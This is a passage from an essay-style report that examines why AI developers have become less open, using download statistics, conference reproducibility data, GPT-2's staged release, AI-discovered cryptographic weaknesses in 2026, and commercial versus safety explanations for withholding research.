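Companies that put their models online have also become less open about how they made them. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied download records from June 2020 to August 2025 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing model weights. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. Trained annotators recorded details such as data sources for 2,875 of the most popular models, which made up about half of all downloads.

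Models whose developers disclosed available training data made up 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025. In 2025, for the first time, downloads of models with open weights but undisclosed data exceeded downloads of models that met the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, which requires information about the data.

This measurement covers the artefact layer, where it separates weights from data. The figure depends on which models people download, so the fall does not mean that half the developers changed their minds. Until late 2022 most downloads were of small models, with an average of 217 million parameters, that sort text or convert it into numbers for other programs to use. Google's BERT is a well-known example. Later, people turned to much larger models that generate text and images. If a user switches from a model with documented data to one without, the share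 falls even though neither developer has changed its policy.

The measure can fall when developers release more. GPT-4 doesn't appear in these records because OpenAI never released its weights. If OpenAI put them online without the training data, outsiders would gain a great deal, but each download would lower the share of downloads that go to models with disclosed data.

The supply of downloadable material has meanwhile grown quickly. Stanford HAI reports that uploads to Hugging Face have tripled since 2023 and that GitHub, a site for sharing code, had 5.58 million AI projects by 2025. Google, Meta and OpenAI held between 40 and 60% of downloads before late 2022, but their share is now much smaller. Longpre and colleagues attribute 17.1% of the downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025 to Chinese developers, 15.8% to American ones, and most of the rest to international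 groups and individuals without a known affiliation.

### Ten times as many conference papers

The best evidence about researchers in general comes from the five conferences that Coakley and colleagues studied. Together the conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, an average growth of about 26% a year. One of the five did not meet in 2014, so the true growth was slightly slower.

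The papers also became more complete. In 2014, 11% of the empirical papers came with code and used data open to everyone, while 29% offered neither. By 2024, 64% offered both and only 4% neither. Coakley and colleagues checked each paper for seven kinds of information that help others repeat an experiment, including the hardware and the split between training and test data. The share of papers with at least five of the seven rose from 8% to 43%, but only 1.7% of the 2024 papers had all seven.

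From these figures they estimated how many results an outsider could reproduce. An earlier study had reproduced 86% of the papers that shared both code and data, and 33% of those that shared only data. In 2024, 64% of papers shared both and another 27% used open data without sharing code, so the estimate is

$$0.64\times0.86+0.27\times0.33\approx0.64.$$

The same calculation for 2014, with 11% and 57%, gives 28%. The estimate more than doubled, but its success rates come from tiny samples (six of seven papers for code and data, and five of fifteen for data alone). The calculation also assumes that the rates were the same in every year and treats papers with private data as impossible to reproduce. The rise in sharing is much better established than the estimated rise in reproducibility.

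Shared code does not always work, either. Coakley and colleagues mention an earlier attempt to run the code from 601 computer science papers, which succeeded for 48.3% of them.

Conference organisers probably deserve some credit for the improvement. In 2019 NeurIPS became the first of the five conferences to give authors a checklist of information to include. The share of its papers that described their hardware had been rising by less than one percentage point a year, but afterwards it rose by almost twelve. Code sharing, by contrast, was already growing at a similar pace before the checklist. Authors at academic conferences were describing their hardware more often than ever when OpenAI declined to name the hardware behind GPT-4.

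These statistics cannot include papers that companies never submitted, but it would take an extremely large number of missing papers to reverse the result. Suppose companies withheld 1,000 empirical papers from the five conferences in 2024. Strauss and colleagues counted slightly fewer than that in Google DeepMind's entire output on generative AI over five years. Even if all 1,000 were counted as papers that shared nothing, the share with both code and data would fall only from 64% to about 59%, so the field as a whole had clearly not closed by 2024.

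By the same arithmetic, a conference average reveals little about the frontier labs. If Google had kept the Transformer secret in 2017, that year's statistics would have been one paper short. Lists of the most-cited papers are not much better at showing such a loss, because their length is fixed. Stanford HAI found that China's share of the 100 most-cited AI papers rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024. Better research in China could explain the rise, but so could American labs withholding papers that would otherwise have made the list.

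## Which research has been withheld because it was dangerous?

A count of papers can show that some are missing, but not why. The reason is easier to judge when a developer says it is withholding something because it is dangerous and outsiders later learn enough to assess that claim. Such cases are rare. OpenAI kept the full version of its language model GPT-2 private for almost nine months in 2019. In 2022 and 2023, Google and Meta published papers on new image and voice generators but did not release the programs. In late 2026, AI companies told the US government about weaknesses in encryption but told the public almost nothing. MIRI and Conjecture also cited danger, but outsiders cannot examine the work they withheld.

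### GPT-2's staged release

When OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, it published a paper and the smallest of four versions, but withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on eight million web pages to predict the next word of a text. Given a sentence or two, it could continue in the same style for several paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages.

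In the announcement, OpenAI quoted its Charter's forecast from ten months earlier that it would publish less, and said GPT-2 might be the beginning of the safety and security concerns it had predicted.

It then released the larger versions in steps while watching for misuse, a practice now called staged release.

| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | What else OpenAI released |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | The paper and code for generating text |
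| May | 355 million | Samples of GPT-2's writing, for research on detecting it |
| 20 August | 774 million | A six-month review and a model agreement for sharing the full version with research partners |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's writing |

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019, it withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, but published most of the method. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford et al., 2019) gives the number and width of the layers in all four versions of the model, and describes how the team collected web pages by following links that Reddit users had approved.

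Other people could work from OpenAI's description of GPT-2. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had trained a copy of the full-size model and would release it. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI, partly because he did not want to undermine an early attempt at caution, and his copy proved weaker than the original. In its August review OpenAI called coordination between developers "difficult, but possible", and noted that nobody had yet publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, released one. They had trained it with about $50,000 of cloud computing, and argued that anybody who wanted to misuse such a model could do the same.

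OpenAI's evidence on the danger was mixed. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full version 6.91, so the full version was only slightly more credible than the 774-million one. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's texts, which OpenAI considered too few to rely on the detector alone. But OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse, and it released the full version in November.

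Many researchers had objected from the start. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and preventing others from reproducing its work, and said other groups were already studying similar models. Hugh Zhang argued in *Dear OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that the public would be safer if it was familiar with the technology. He wrote that people know pictures can be faked because they know about Photoshop. Others suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity, and its claim that the model was too dangerous to release brought far more attention than a paper on language modelling normally receives.

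OpenAI would nevertheless probably have released GPT-2 at once if it had thought the model harmless. It had released the code and weights of GPT-2's predecessor in June 2018, it was not selling GPT-2, and it released the full model once it judged the risk to be small. The case therefore meets the strict test for cause, whether or not the fear was justified. Altman has since called the fear misplaced, and no major propaganda campaign using GPT-2 came to light after the full release. The lack of misuse before November is weaker evidence that the fear was misplaced, because few people had the full model for most of that time.

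### What other developers adopted

Some large companies later did the same, publishing papers that explained their methods but withholding the programs. In May 2022, researchers at Google described Imagen, which draws pictures from written descriptions, and said they would not release its code or a public demonstration because people might misuse it. In June 2023, Meta gave the same reason for withholding Voicebox, which can imitate a voice from a two-second recording.

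Danger may well explain why Google withheld Imagen in May 2022, but it is a weaker explanation for why Google went on withholding its weights. In August 2022 the start-up Stability AI put the weights of a similar image generator, Stable Diffusion, online for anyone to download. Google could no longer keep such tools from the public by withholding its own, but it still did not release Imagen's weights, and in 2023 it began selling access to Imagen.

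Conferences and industry bodies asked researchers to think about harm, but not necessarily to keep their work private. In 2020 NeurIPS required authors to include a statement on how their research might affect society, for good or ill. The following year it replaced the statement with checklist questions. Authors answered these when they submitted a paper, and by then they had usually decided to publish it and might already have put it online.

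The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose founders included Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon, issued *Managing the Risks of AI Research* in 2021. It asked researchers to disclose more about their work and discuss its possible harms. It asked research managers to review those harms earlier and to commend staff who identified them. It also asked conferences and journals to consider harm in peer review and to set up a separate process for papers that raised serious risks. That process could delay or change a paper, but none of the six recommendations specified which kinds of results should stay private.

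In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Baobao Zhang and colleagues reported a survey of 524 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. About 59% agreed that institutions should review research for potential harm before publication. They were surveyed in the autumn of 2019, shortly before OpenAI released the full GPT-2, so the subject was fresh. Only about one in six of the people invited answered, and those who did may have cared more about the subject. Respondents who supported review did not necessarily support secrecy, since reviewers could approve every paper.

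By 2021, GPT-2 had helped make misuse a respectable topic among AI researchers, but they had no shared rule for deciding what to withhold.

### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford, suggested how to decide whether to withhold research in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). Security researchers often argue that publishing a flaw makes everyone safer because people then fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that this depends on the flaw, and that AI researchers should not assume it holds for their own work.

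They first consider what attackers would know without the publication. If attackers already have the knowledge, or will soon find it themselves, publishing it gives them little. They then consider whether attackers could use the knowledge, because a result that requires rare skills or expensive equipment helps few criminals. The same two considerations apply to defenders, who may be unaware of a danger or unable to act on a technical paper.

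Defenders also need a remedy. Publication can help them find one by drawing more people to the problem, but only if a good solution exists. Even then, the solution has to reach everyone at risk, which may be cheap or extremely expensive. Publishing makes misuse less likely overall when it helps defenders more than it helps attackers.

A simple calculation shows how the time needed for repairs affects the choice. Let $T_p$ be the number of days that systems stay exposed if the finder publishes immediately, and $T_s$ the number if the finder tells only those who can repair them. Suppose that attackers would have the flaw anyway for a fraction $q$ of the second period. Immediate publication leaves fewer days on which attackers can use the flaw if

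$$T_p<qT_s.$$

If repairing a flaw privately takes 90 days and attackers would know about it for a fifth of that time, publishing it is better only if that gets the systems repaired within 18 days. This assumes that every day of exposure is equally harmful and that attackers can use a published flaw at once.

For an ordinary software flaw, the usual compromise is to tell the maker first and publish once a patch is ready. A recent example is PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of the web. The Free Press Journal reports that the security firm Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find two critical flaws in it, and that another firm, Wiz, found them separately. If two firms can find the same flaws, attackers may well find them too, so keeping them secret for long would have given little protection. PHP's developers issued emergency patches on 21 October 2026. Attempts to exploit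 the flaws then surged while the patches still had to reach a very large number of websites, and some organisations took their sites offline.

A weakness in encryption is harder to repair. Banks, browsers, phones and government networks all have to move to a new method, often together, because both ends of a connection must use the same one. In June 2026 President Trump gave US agencies until 2035 to finish moving to encryption designed to resist quantum computers (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). With nine years of exposure and the same value of $q$, publication would have to reduce the work to less than two years. Replacing the method also cannot protect messages that an adversary has already copied and stored.

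Few organisations will pay for a difficult change if the flaw that makes it necessary is kept completely secret. Whoever found the flaw can partly solve this by publishing a warning and withholding the method of attack, but the public then has to trust the warning without being able to check it.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought that misuse of AI would often be harder to remedy than a software flaw. For example, a model that writes convincing lies exploits people's trust, which nobody can patch. Their framework covers misuse but does not settle the worry about races between developers, which made DeepMind hesitate over its Chinchilla paper.

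### Fission, codes and influenza

Nuclear physicists had also faced the choice of whether to publish dangerous research. After physicists rebuffed Leo Szilard's first appeals for secrecy about nuclear fission, a French team published measurements in April 1939 suggesting that a chain reaction was possible. In *Scientists with a Secret* (1976), the historian of physics Spencer Weart describes how American physicists organised voluntary censorship in 1940. Journal editors sent papers about uranium to a committee, which could hold them back. Some papers appeared after the war with their original submission dates, so the physicists who wrote them kept the credit. The censorship kept important results from Germany, but it could not hide that the Americans had stopped publishing. According to David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed in 1942 that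 his American colleagues no longer wrote about fission. He took this as a sign of secret work and urged Stalin to start a Soviet project.

Academic cryptographers, by contrast, kept publishing. In July 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, warned that presenting new cryptographic research at an international meeting might violate export laws. Martin Hellman of Stanford University went ahead anyway. The dispute led to an arrangement in 1981 that let researchers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication, as Steven Levy recounts in *Crypto* (2001), but very little research was withheld as a result. The open research of those years produced methods that later protected commerce on the internet, so in this case publication mainly helped defenders.

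The influenza research was only delayed. In 2011 two laboratories, in Rotterdam and Wisconsin, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. That December an American advisory board recommended publishing the papers without the details needed to repeat the work. In March 2012, after seeing revised versions, the board reversed its recommendation, voting unanimously for one paper and 12 to 6 for the other. Both appeared in full that spring and summer. The authorities had found no practical way to give the sensitive details only to the scientists who needed them.

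The fission committee could work because few people were able to do the research, most of them agreed on who the enemy was, and war was already under way. GPT-2 was closer to the influenza case, since its developer delayed publication by months and eventually released everything. No AI lab tried to hide a cryptographic discovery until AI models became good enough at mathematics to make one.

### Code-breaking research at OpenAI and Anthropic

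In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that the US standards agency NIST was considering as protection against quantum computers. CzechCrunch's *Může AI roztavit internet?* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found the attack in about 60 hours, using about $100,000 of computing. The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it. By Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, publishing the attack was an easy decision, because it warned the people choosing the standard before others came to depend on HAWK.

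That autumn, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, reportedly told researchers to stop giving the company's models mathematical problems whose solutions could break encryption, warning that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". The news site The Information reported the message on 30 November, and CzechCrunch dates the message itself to 12 November. OpenAI also reportedly moved its research on breaking encryption to a need-to-know basis.

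According to the Free Press Journal, the order restricted the work but let some people continue it. *OpenAI waarschuwt voor AI bij wiskundige vraagstukken*, a Dutch wire report on Nieuws.nl, describes a broader request to stop using the models on mathematical and algorithmic problems. OpenAI has not confirmed the message or released its text, so its exact scope is uncertain.

If the reports are accurate, OpenAI went further than withholding papers and tried to prevent most of its researchers from making the dangerous discovery at all. MIRI, by contrast, had introduced secrecy partly so that its researchers could explore ideas freely before deciding what was safe to release. OpenAI's approach leaves less information to leak, but someone else may find the weakness first and publish it without warning. OpenAI has also released models that outsiders can run on their own computers, and it cannot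 tell those users which problems to avoid.

Anthropic published four papers on 30 November about lattice cryptography, which protects data with mathematical problems that experts believe even quantum computers cannot solve. An unreleased Claude model found the results. One paper describes a quantum attack on the problems behind two new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The other three support the security of lattice-based methods.

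The attack is faster than earlier ones only for keys far larger than anyone uses. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose an old method takes $2^n$ steps for a key of size $n$, and a new one takes

$$2^{1000+n/2}.$$

The new method is faster once $n$ is above 2,000, but at $n=200$ it takes $2^{1100}$ steps, compared with $2^{200}$ for the old method. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that Anthropic's actual attack would need far more than $2^{1000}$ operations against even the lowest security level of the standards. That is more than $10^{300}$ operations, while the observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms.

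Anthropic had sent drafts to cryptographers on 16 November and informed the US government. In the statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), it said its tests had found that the attack could not threaten widely used systems. It said it was publishing "the most impactful full papers and proofs" so that others could test them and design stronger standards. The wording implies that Anthropic had other results it was not publishing in full, but the company did not describe them.

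Publishing looks reasonable because attackers cannot use the method today, while defenders get an early warning about standards meant to last for decades. The remaining risk is that someone improves the attack. Independent cryptographers who saw the papers in advance expected others to make it more efficient, but did not know whether it could ever become practical. A computer had verified the proofs in Lean, a language for formal proofs, but human mathematicians had not yet checked them, and only AI models had compared the formal statements with the papers.

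Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), praised the work in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). He said people would trust cryptography only if those with the best tools tried to break it. He belongs to the group that reviewed the papers, so his praise is informed but not independent.

### What two weeks of silence cost

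Rumours spread while the cryptographers were reading the drafts. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert at the University of Texas, wrote on his blog that he was "virtually certain" the labs were withholding important cryptographic discoveries, though he later crossed the comment out. An app developer then claimed to have heard that a lab had broken RSA, an encryption method that protects much of the internet, and Elon Musk replied that he had heard the same. Anthropic's papers did not concern RSA. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* recounts how the claims spread while the labs said nothing.

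Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, reassured the public himself that the result did not affect major cryptocurrencies. He later asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle", according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). Anthropic could have said earlier, without revealing the method, that RSA was safe. The panic therefore resulted from how Anthropic handled the delay, and was not an unavoidable consequence of having outsiders check the papers.

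Chris Peikert, another member of the review group, wanted the labs to report failed attacks as well as successful ones, and to give academic cryptographers access to their most capable models. Reports of failed attacks usually give criminals little help, and defenders can learn from them which methods have survived serious testing. But if a lab published its failures against nine methods and nothing about a tenth, readers would wonder what it had found, as Flerov had wondered about the American physicists. A lab could reduce this problem by publishing on a fixed schedule, with a delay long enough to repair whatever its models had broken.

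### The discovery that nobody has described

Matishak and Martin report that, two days after Anthropic's release, the NSA and two other US agencies said AI companies had told the government about new findings that weaken some of the cryptography people now rely on. The agencies did not name the companies or the systems, and said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption.

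This was apparently a different finding from Anthropic's published attack, according to a US official in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The official would not say which companies had made the disclosures. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that he had been briefed and called the matter "a big deal". "No, we can't give you all the details yet," he added, in a post quoted in WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and five other companies issued a joint statement supporting the government's advice.

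These discoveries are the strongest evidence so far that AI companies withhold research results because the results are dangerous. The companies publish comparable work when they consider it harmless. Anthropic released its lattice papers that same week, and OpenAI had released hundreds of mathematical results in October. A company also has a commercial reason to announce that it can weaken a code in everyday use, because the proof would attract enormous attention. This pattern suggests that the companies that made the disclosures would otherwise have published. If so, the case meets the strict test for cause.

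Outsiders still cannot tell how serious the danger was. The agencies' assurance that there was no widespread threat is consistent with either a minor weakness or a serious one in a system that few people use. The NSA had for years been urging organisations to change their encryption, so it had a reason to emphasise any finding that supported its advice. It also collects foreign intelligence, and a weakness known only to the agency and a few companies could help it do so. Nothing in the reports indicates that the NSA is using the discoveries this way, but outsiders cannot check.

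The companies' secrecy may also be temporary. Prince's "yet" suggests that more details will follow, perhaps once the affected organisations have replaced the weak systems. If the companies publish then, that would be further evidence that they delayed because of the danger.

### Proofs withheld for checking, and proofs released in bulk

Labs also withhold results that pose no apparent danger. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had solved three long-standing mathematical problems, but it released the model's output for only two. One extends the Kakeya conjecture, about turning an infinitely thin needle in as little space as possible, to any number of dimensions. The other disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a proposed limit on how quickly any algorithm can solve a certain kind of problem.

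OpenAI kept the third proof private. It is 1,147 pages long and concerns Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics. A committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with it and wants to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Physicists already assume that the theory is sound, so a proof would hardly help anyone cause harm. The disproof that OpenAI released is closer to being dangerous, because cryptography also depends on some problems taking a very long time to solve, so danger cannot explain why OpenAI released the disproof and withheld the proof.

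There are good reasons to check a proof before publishing it. When OpenAI released its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe moving fluids, it included a version that a computer had verified. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge later showed that the verified version did not match the paper. Hansen thought the verified version did solve the problem, and OpenAI said its models might have produced two different proofs. Such mistakes waste a lot of readers' time. But a five-person committee is slow to check a proof of more than a thousand pages, and publication would let every specialist look for errors. OpenAI could have published the Yang–Mills proof with a clear warning that nobody had confirmed it.

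On 6 October, OpenAI put 722 manuscripts online, covering 372 groups of results, with rules for correcting and citing them. It did not release the model that had produced them. Mathematicians can check the arguments, but they cannot find out how many failed attempts preceded them or try the model on related problems.

The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, called the release a demonstration of power and not of scholarship, The Indian Express reports. An advisory group that OpenAI had consulted at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton raised a stronger objection, which releasing more proofs would not address. The group opposed testing advanced problems on models that only the companies can use, because this could create a two-tier system in which the labs get ahead of everyone else.

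Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, accepted that a technique for breaking the encryption behind online commerce could legitimately stay secret. But he found it deeply objectionable for private companies to own fundamental knowledge, Infobae reported, and feared that people might one day have to pay for a chatbot to understand new research. OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised $5 million to a fund that gives some mathematicians access to their models. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London, who was born in Romania, pointed out that no institution there can apply.

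## Does commerce explain the decline better than safety?

OpenAI's decision not to disclose GPT-4's size and Google's policy of putting products before papers are very different from keeping a way to break encryption secret. Safety concerns could still explain both, but so could commercial interests. Either motive would lead labs to publish less as AI improves, because better models can do more harm and make more money, though the two explanations differ in their details.

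| | If danger drove the closing | If commerce drove it |
|---|---|---|
| When labs close | After signs that their models can do serious harm | When models start to earn money or a rival catches up |
| What they withhold | Dangerous results, whatever they are worth | Valuable or embarrassing results, however harmless |
| Who decides | People responsible for safety | People responsible for products |
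| Which firms close | Those most worried about danger | Those that sell access to their models |
| What reopens research | The danger passes or proves small | The secret loses its value, or openness starts to pay |

These predictions fit the fear of misuse best. A lab that fears a race between developers would want to keep its methods from rivals, and so would a lab protecting its income. This makes the safety explanation much harder to test when the concern is a race.

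### Why companies publish, and when they stop

Large American companies were retreating from scientific research long before people worried about publishing AI research. *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2020) covers 3,807 listed manufacturing firms from 1980 to 2015. It treats a patent's citation of a company's scientific paper as a sign that the inventor used the research. Companies published more when their own inventions drew on their papers, and less when their rivals' inventions did. Investors also valued a company's research less when rivals were using it.

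Their model has two competing companies, of which only the first does research. It chooses the amount of research, $r_0$, that satisfies

$$\frac{\partial \Pi_0}{\partial d_1}\frac{\partial d_1}{\partial r_0}-d_0\frac{\partial \varphi}{\partial r_0}-\gamma=0.$$

The first term is the profit a company loses because its research helps the rival innovate. The second is what the research saves the company on its own innovations, and $\gamma$ is the cost of one more unit of research. If the rival gets better at using the research, that lost profit grows and the company does less research. This result may not hold if each company also adjusts its plans to the other's.

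Xerox is their example of both effects. In the 1970s its Palo Alto laboratory made discoveries that Apple, Microsoft and 3Com exploited, but it also produced the laser printer, which for a time earned Xerox enough to justify the laboratory. Google had a similar experience with the Transformer when a competitor built the first hugely popular product based on it.

Arora and colleagues do not claim to have proved cause and effect. They also measure research by counting papers, so they cannot distinguish a company that has stopped doing research from one that has stopped publishing it. Frontier labs are in the second position, and a simpler calculation describes their choice. Suppose publishing a result is worth $B$ to a lab in recruitment and reputation, and that rivals who read it will take a share $s$ of the lab's revenue $R$. The lab gains by publishing if

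$$B>sR.$$

To use invented figures, if the benefit of publishing $B$ is $5 million and the share of revenue lost by publishing $s$ is 1%, a lab with revenue of $100 million loses only $1 million by publishing, so it should publish. If its revenue grows to $10 billion, it loses $100 million by publishing and should stop, even if nobody at the lab has changed their mind about danger or the value of open science.

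Patents could let a company publish its research and still profit from it, but they work better for drugs than for AI training methods. A drug patent covers the molecule that the company sells, and a copy is easy to identify. A better way of training a model leaves few traces in the finished product, so a company can hardly tell whether a rival is using it. An AI company that publishes a method therefore often gives it away. Nur Ahmed, who studies corporate AI research at MIT, pointed out in *The Big Reveal* (2022), a seminar abstract, that publications give a company no property rights and make it easier for others to take its ideas.

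AI companies nevertheless published more in the 2010s, while corporate science in general declined. Philipp Hartmann attributes this partly to data, an argument he had also made with Joachim Henkel in *The Rise of Corporate Science in AI* (2020). A company that owns data nobody else has can publish an algorithm and still keep most of the profit, because the algorithm is of limited use to competitors who lack the data to train it on. Computing power can protect a company in the same way.

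Language models weakened this protection. They learn mostly from public web pages, which OpenAI could collect as easily as Google, and from 2019 Microsoft's investment paid for the computers OpenAI needed to train them. Google's papers then became much more useful to a competitor. This would explain why Google changed its publication rules within months of ChatGPT's launch, even though its researchers had been publishing important work on language models for years.

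### What became of the hiring motive

The main reason to expect companies to keep publishing was that it helped them recruit researchers. Ahmed tested this in *Scientists and Firm-level Appropriation Strategy in Artificial Intelligence Research*, using 200 million American job advertisements and 1.1 million publications. Companies trying harder to recruit AI researchers did publish more, mainly in the fields where they were hiring, but they tended to publish papers with less commercial value. A company could therefore let its researchers publish and still withhold its most valuable results, well before the restrictions of 2023.

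Companies also want to hire people who have published, which is different from wanting to publish. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, followed 150,000 computer scientists and compared authors whose papers a leading AI conference had accepted with similar authors whose papers it had rejected. An accepted paper raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years. Researchers published less after moving. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that these moves reduce the number of public papers by about 1,000 a year in AI and 2,000 in other areas of computer science.

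The moves in the study took place between 2005 and 2020, so researchers who joined these firms were already publishing less before ChatGPT and before most of the worry about dangerous models. Some of the missing papers were probably never written, because the researcher was building a product. A top firm can choose recruits by their publications even if it lets them publish nothing afterwards, because universities fund the papers that show the recruits' ability.

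Researchers also lost bargaining power as experiments became more expensive. Daniel Zhang of Stanford told Albergotti that researchers there often complained of having too little computing power for their doctoral theses. Researchers who want to work on the largest models have few employers to choose from, and if all of them restrict publishing, threatening to leave achieves little. Sutskever had expected openness to matter for recruitment only for a time, and he seems to have been right.

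### When the labs closed

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019, but when it started selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, it did not release the weights. OpenAI said in its announcement that sales would help pay for its research, that few customers could afford to run such a large model themselves, and that it could cut off anyone who misused the service. Three months later Microsoft announced an exclusive licence to GPT-3. Preventing misuse was one of OpenAI's stated reasons, but either the product or the partnership with Microsoft would have been enough to keep the weights private.

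The stricter rules of 2023 came a few months after ChatGPT. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, reports that some observers noticed a broader pattern of developers becoming secretive when their models became economically useful. A developer that kept its models closed could expect to keep more of the value those models created. He cites two studies which found that open-weight models cost 70 to 90% less to use than closed models of the same ability, so the revenue at stake was considerable.

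OpenAI stopped describing how it built its best model more than two years before OpenAI or Anthropic treated a model as seriously dangerous by their own standards. Anthropic first applied its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Two months later, OpenAI treated a model, ChatGPT agent, as highly capable in biology for the first time, also as a precaution.

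This order of events is evidence against fear of misuse as the main cause. It is weaker evidence against fear of a race, because a lab worried about careless competitors would want to withhold its methods before anyone's models became dangerous.

### What they withheld, and who decided

Fear of misuse is a much better reason for withholding weights than for withholding a parameter count. Withholding a method prevents misuse only if criminals could otherwise use it, and a full description of GPT-4 would have helped very few of them. Altman said in 2023 that training it had cost more than $100 million, so only a large company or a government could have used the description to build the model. But anyone with suitable computers can run a model's weights and remove the safeguards.

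Many of the withheld details would also have been safe to share. A list of the books in a training set would be more useful in a copyright lawsuit than in planning a terrorist attack. The unfavourable comparisons that DeepMind's managers reportedly blocked were harmless too. Meanwhile, the labs were selling access to their models to the public, and that access is the easiest way for most people to misuse them.

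Less is known about who made these decisions. Google's head of AI announced the new rule and tied publication to products. DeepMind's internal ethics board considered the dangers of the Chinchilla paper, and DeepMind then published it. OpenAI did not say who chose what to leave out of the GPT-4 report. Only the Google cases clearly favour one explanation, which is commerce.

### Firms that worry and firms that sell

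The most direct way to compare the two explanations is to separate companies that sell access to their best models from those that do not depend on such sales, and then ask how much each worries about danger.

| | Sells its best models | Does not depend on selling models |
|---|---|---|
| Warns strongly about catastrophe | OpenAI since 2020, Anthropic since 2023: closed | OpenAI in 2016–2018: mostly open. MIRI since 2018 and Safe Superintelligence in its first year: closed |
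| Warns less | Mistral's and Alibaba's best commercial models: closed | Meta in 2023–2025, DeepSeek in 2024–2025, the Allen Institute for AI: largely open |

Neither Mistral nor Alibaba needed to fear catastrophe to withhold its best model. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, has dismissed fears that AI might destroy humanity. Mistral became known for models that anyone could download, but in February 2024 it released a more capable one, Mistral Large, only as a paid service, which Microsoft also offered to its own customers. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, similarly released the weights of many of its Qwen models but only sold access to the largest ones, such as Qwen3-Max.

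Safe Superintelligence, the company Sutskever co-founded in June 2024 after leaving OpenAI, is evidence for the safety explanation. It promised to release no product before it had built a safe superintelligence, and disclosed almost nothing about its research. MIRI had also become secretive, although it had nothing to sell. Concern about safety can therefore be enough to make an organisation secretive, though Safe Superintelligence had investors who would eventually want a return.

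DeepSeek published far more than the American labs did. Its technical report of December 2024 on its V3 model gives the number of parameters that the model uses for each token, 37 billion, and the number of tokens in its training data, 14.8 trillion. A reader can again apply the rule of thumb that worked for GPT-3:

$$6\times(37\times10^{9})\times(14.8\times10^{12})\approx3.3\times10^{24}$$

operations, about ten times as many as GPT-3 needed. DeepSeek also stated which chips it had used and for how many hours. In January 2025 its paper on the R1 model explained how it had trained a model to reason, and even described two approaches that had failed. OpenAI had announced o1 four months earlier and kept both its method and its raw reasoning secret. DeepSeek did not release R1's training data or training code, however, so the website Hugging Face started a public project to recreate the missing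 parts.

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese business publication 36Kr in July 2024 that secrecy gave a company only a temporary lead, since even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. He said DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing, and that researchers found it rewarding when others built on their work. DeepSeek could take this position because its money came from High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund, and it did not depend on selling its models. His comments also show that attracting researchers was still a reason to publish at a company with less revenue to protect.

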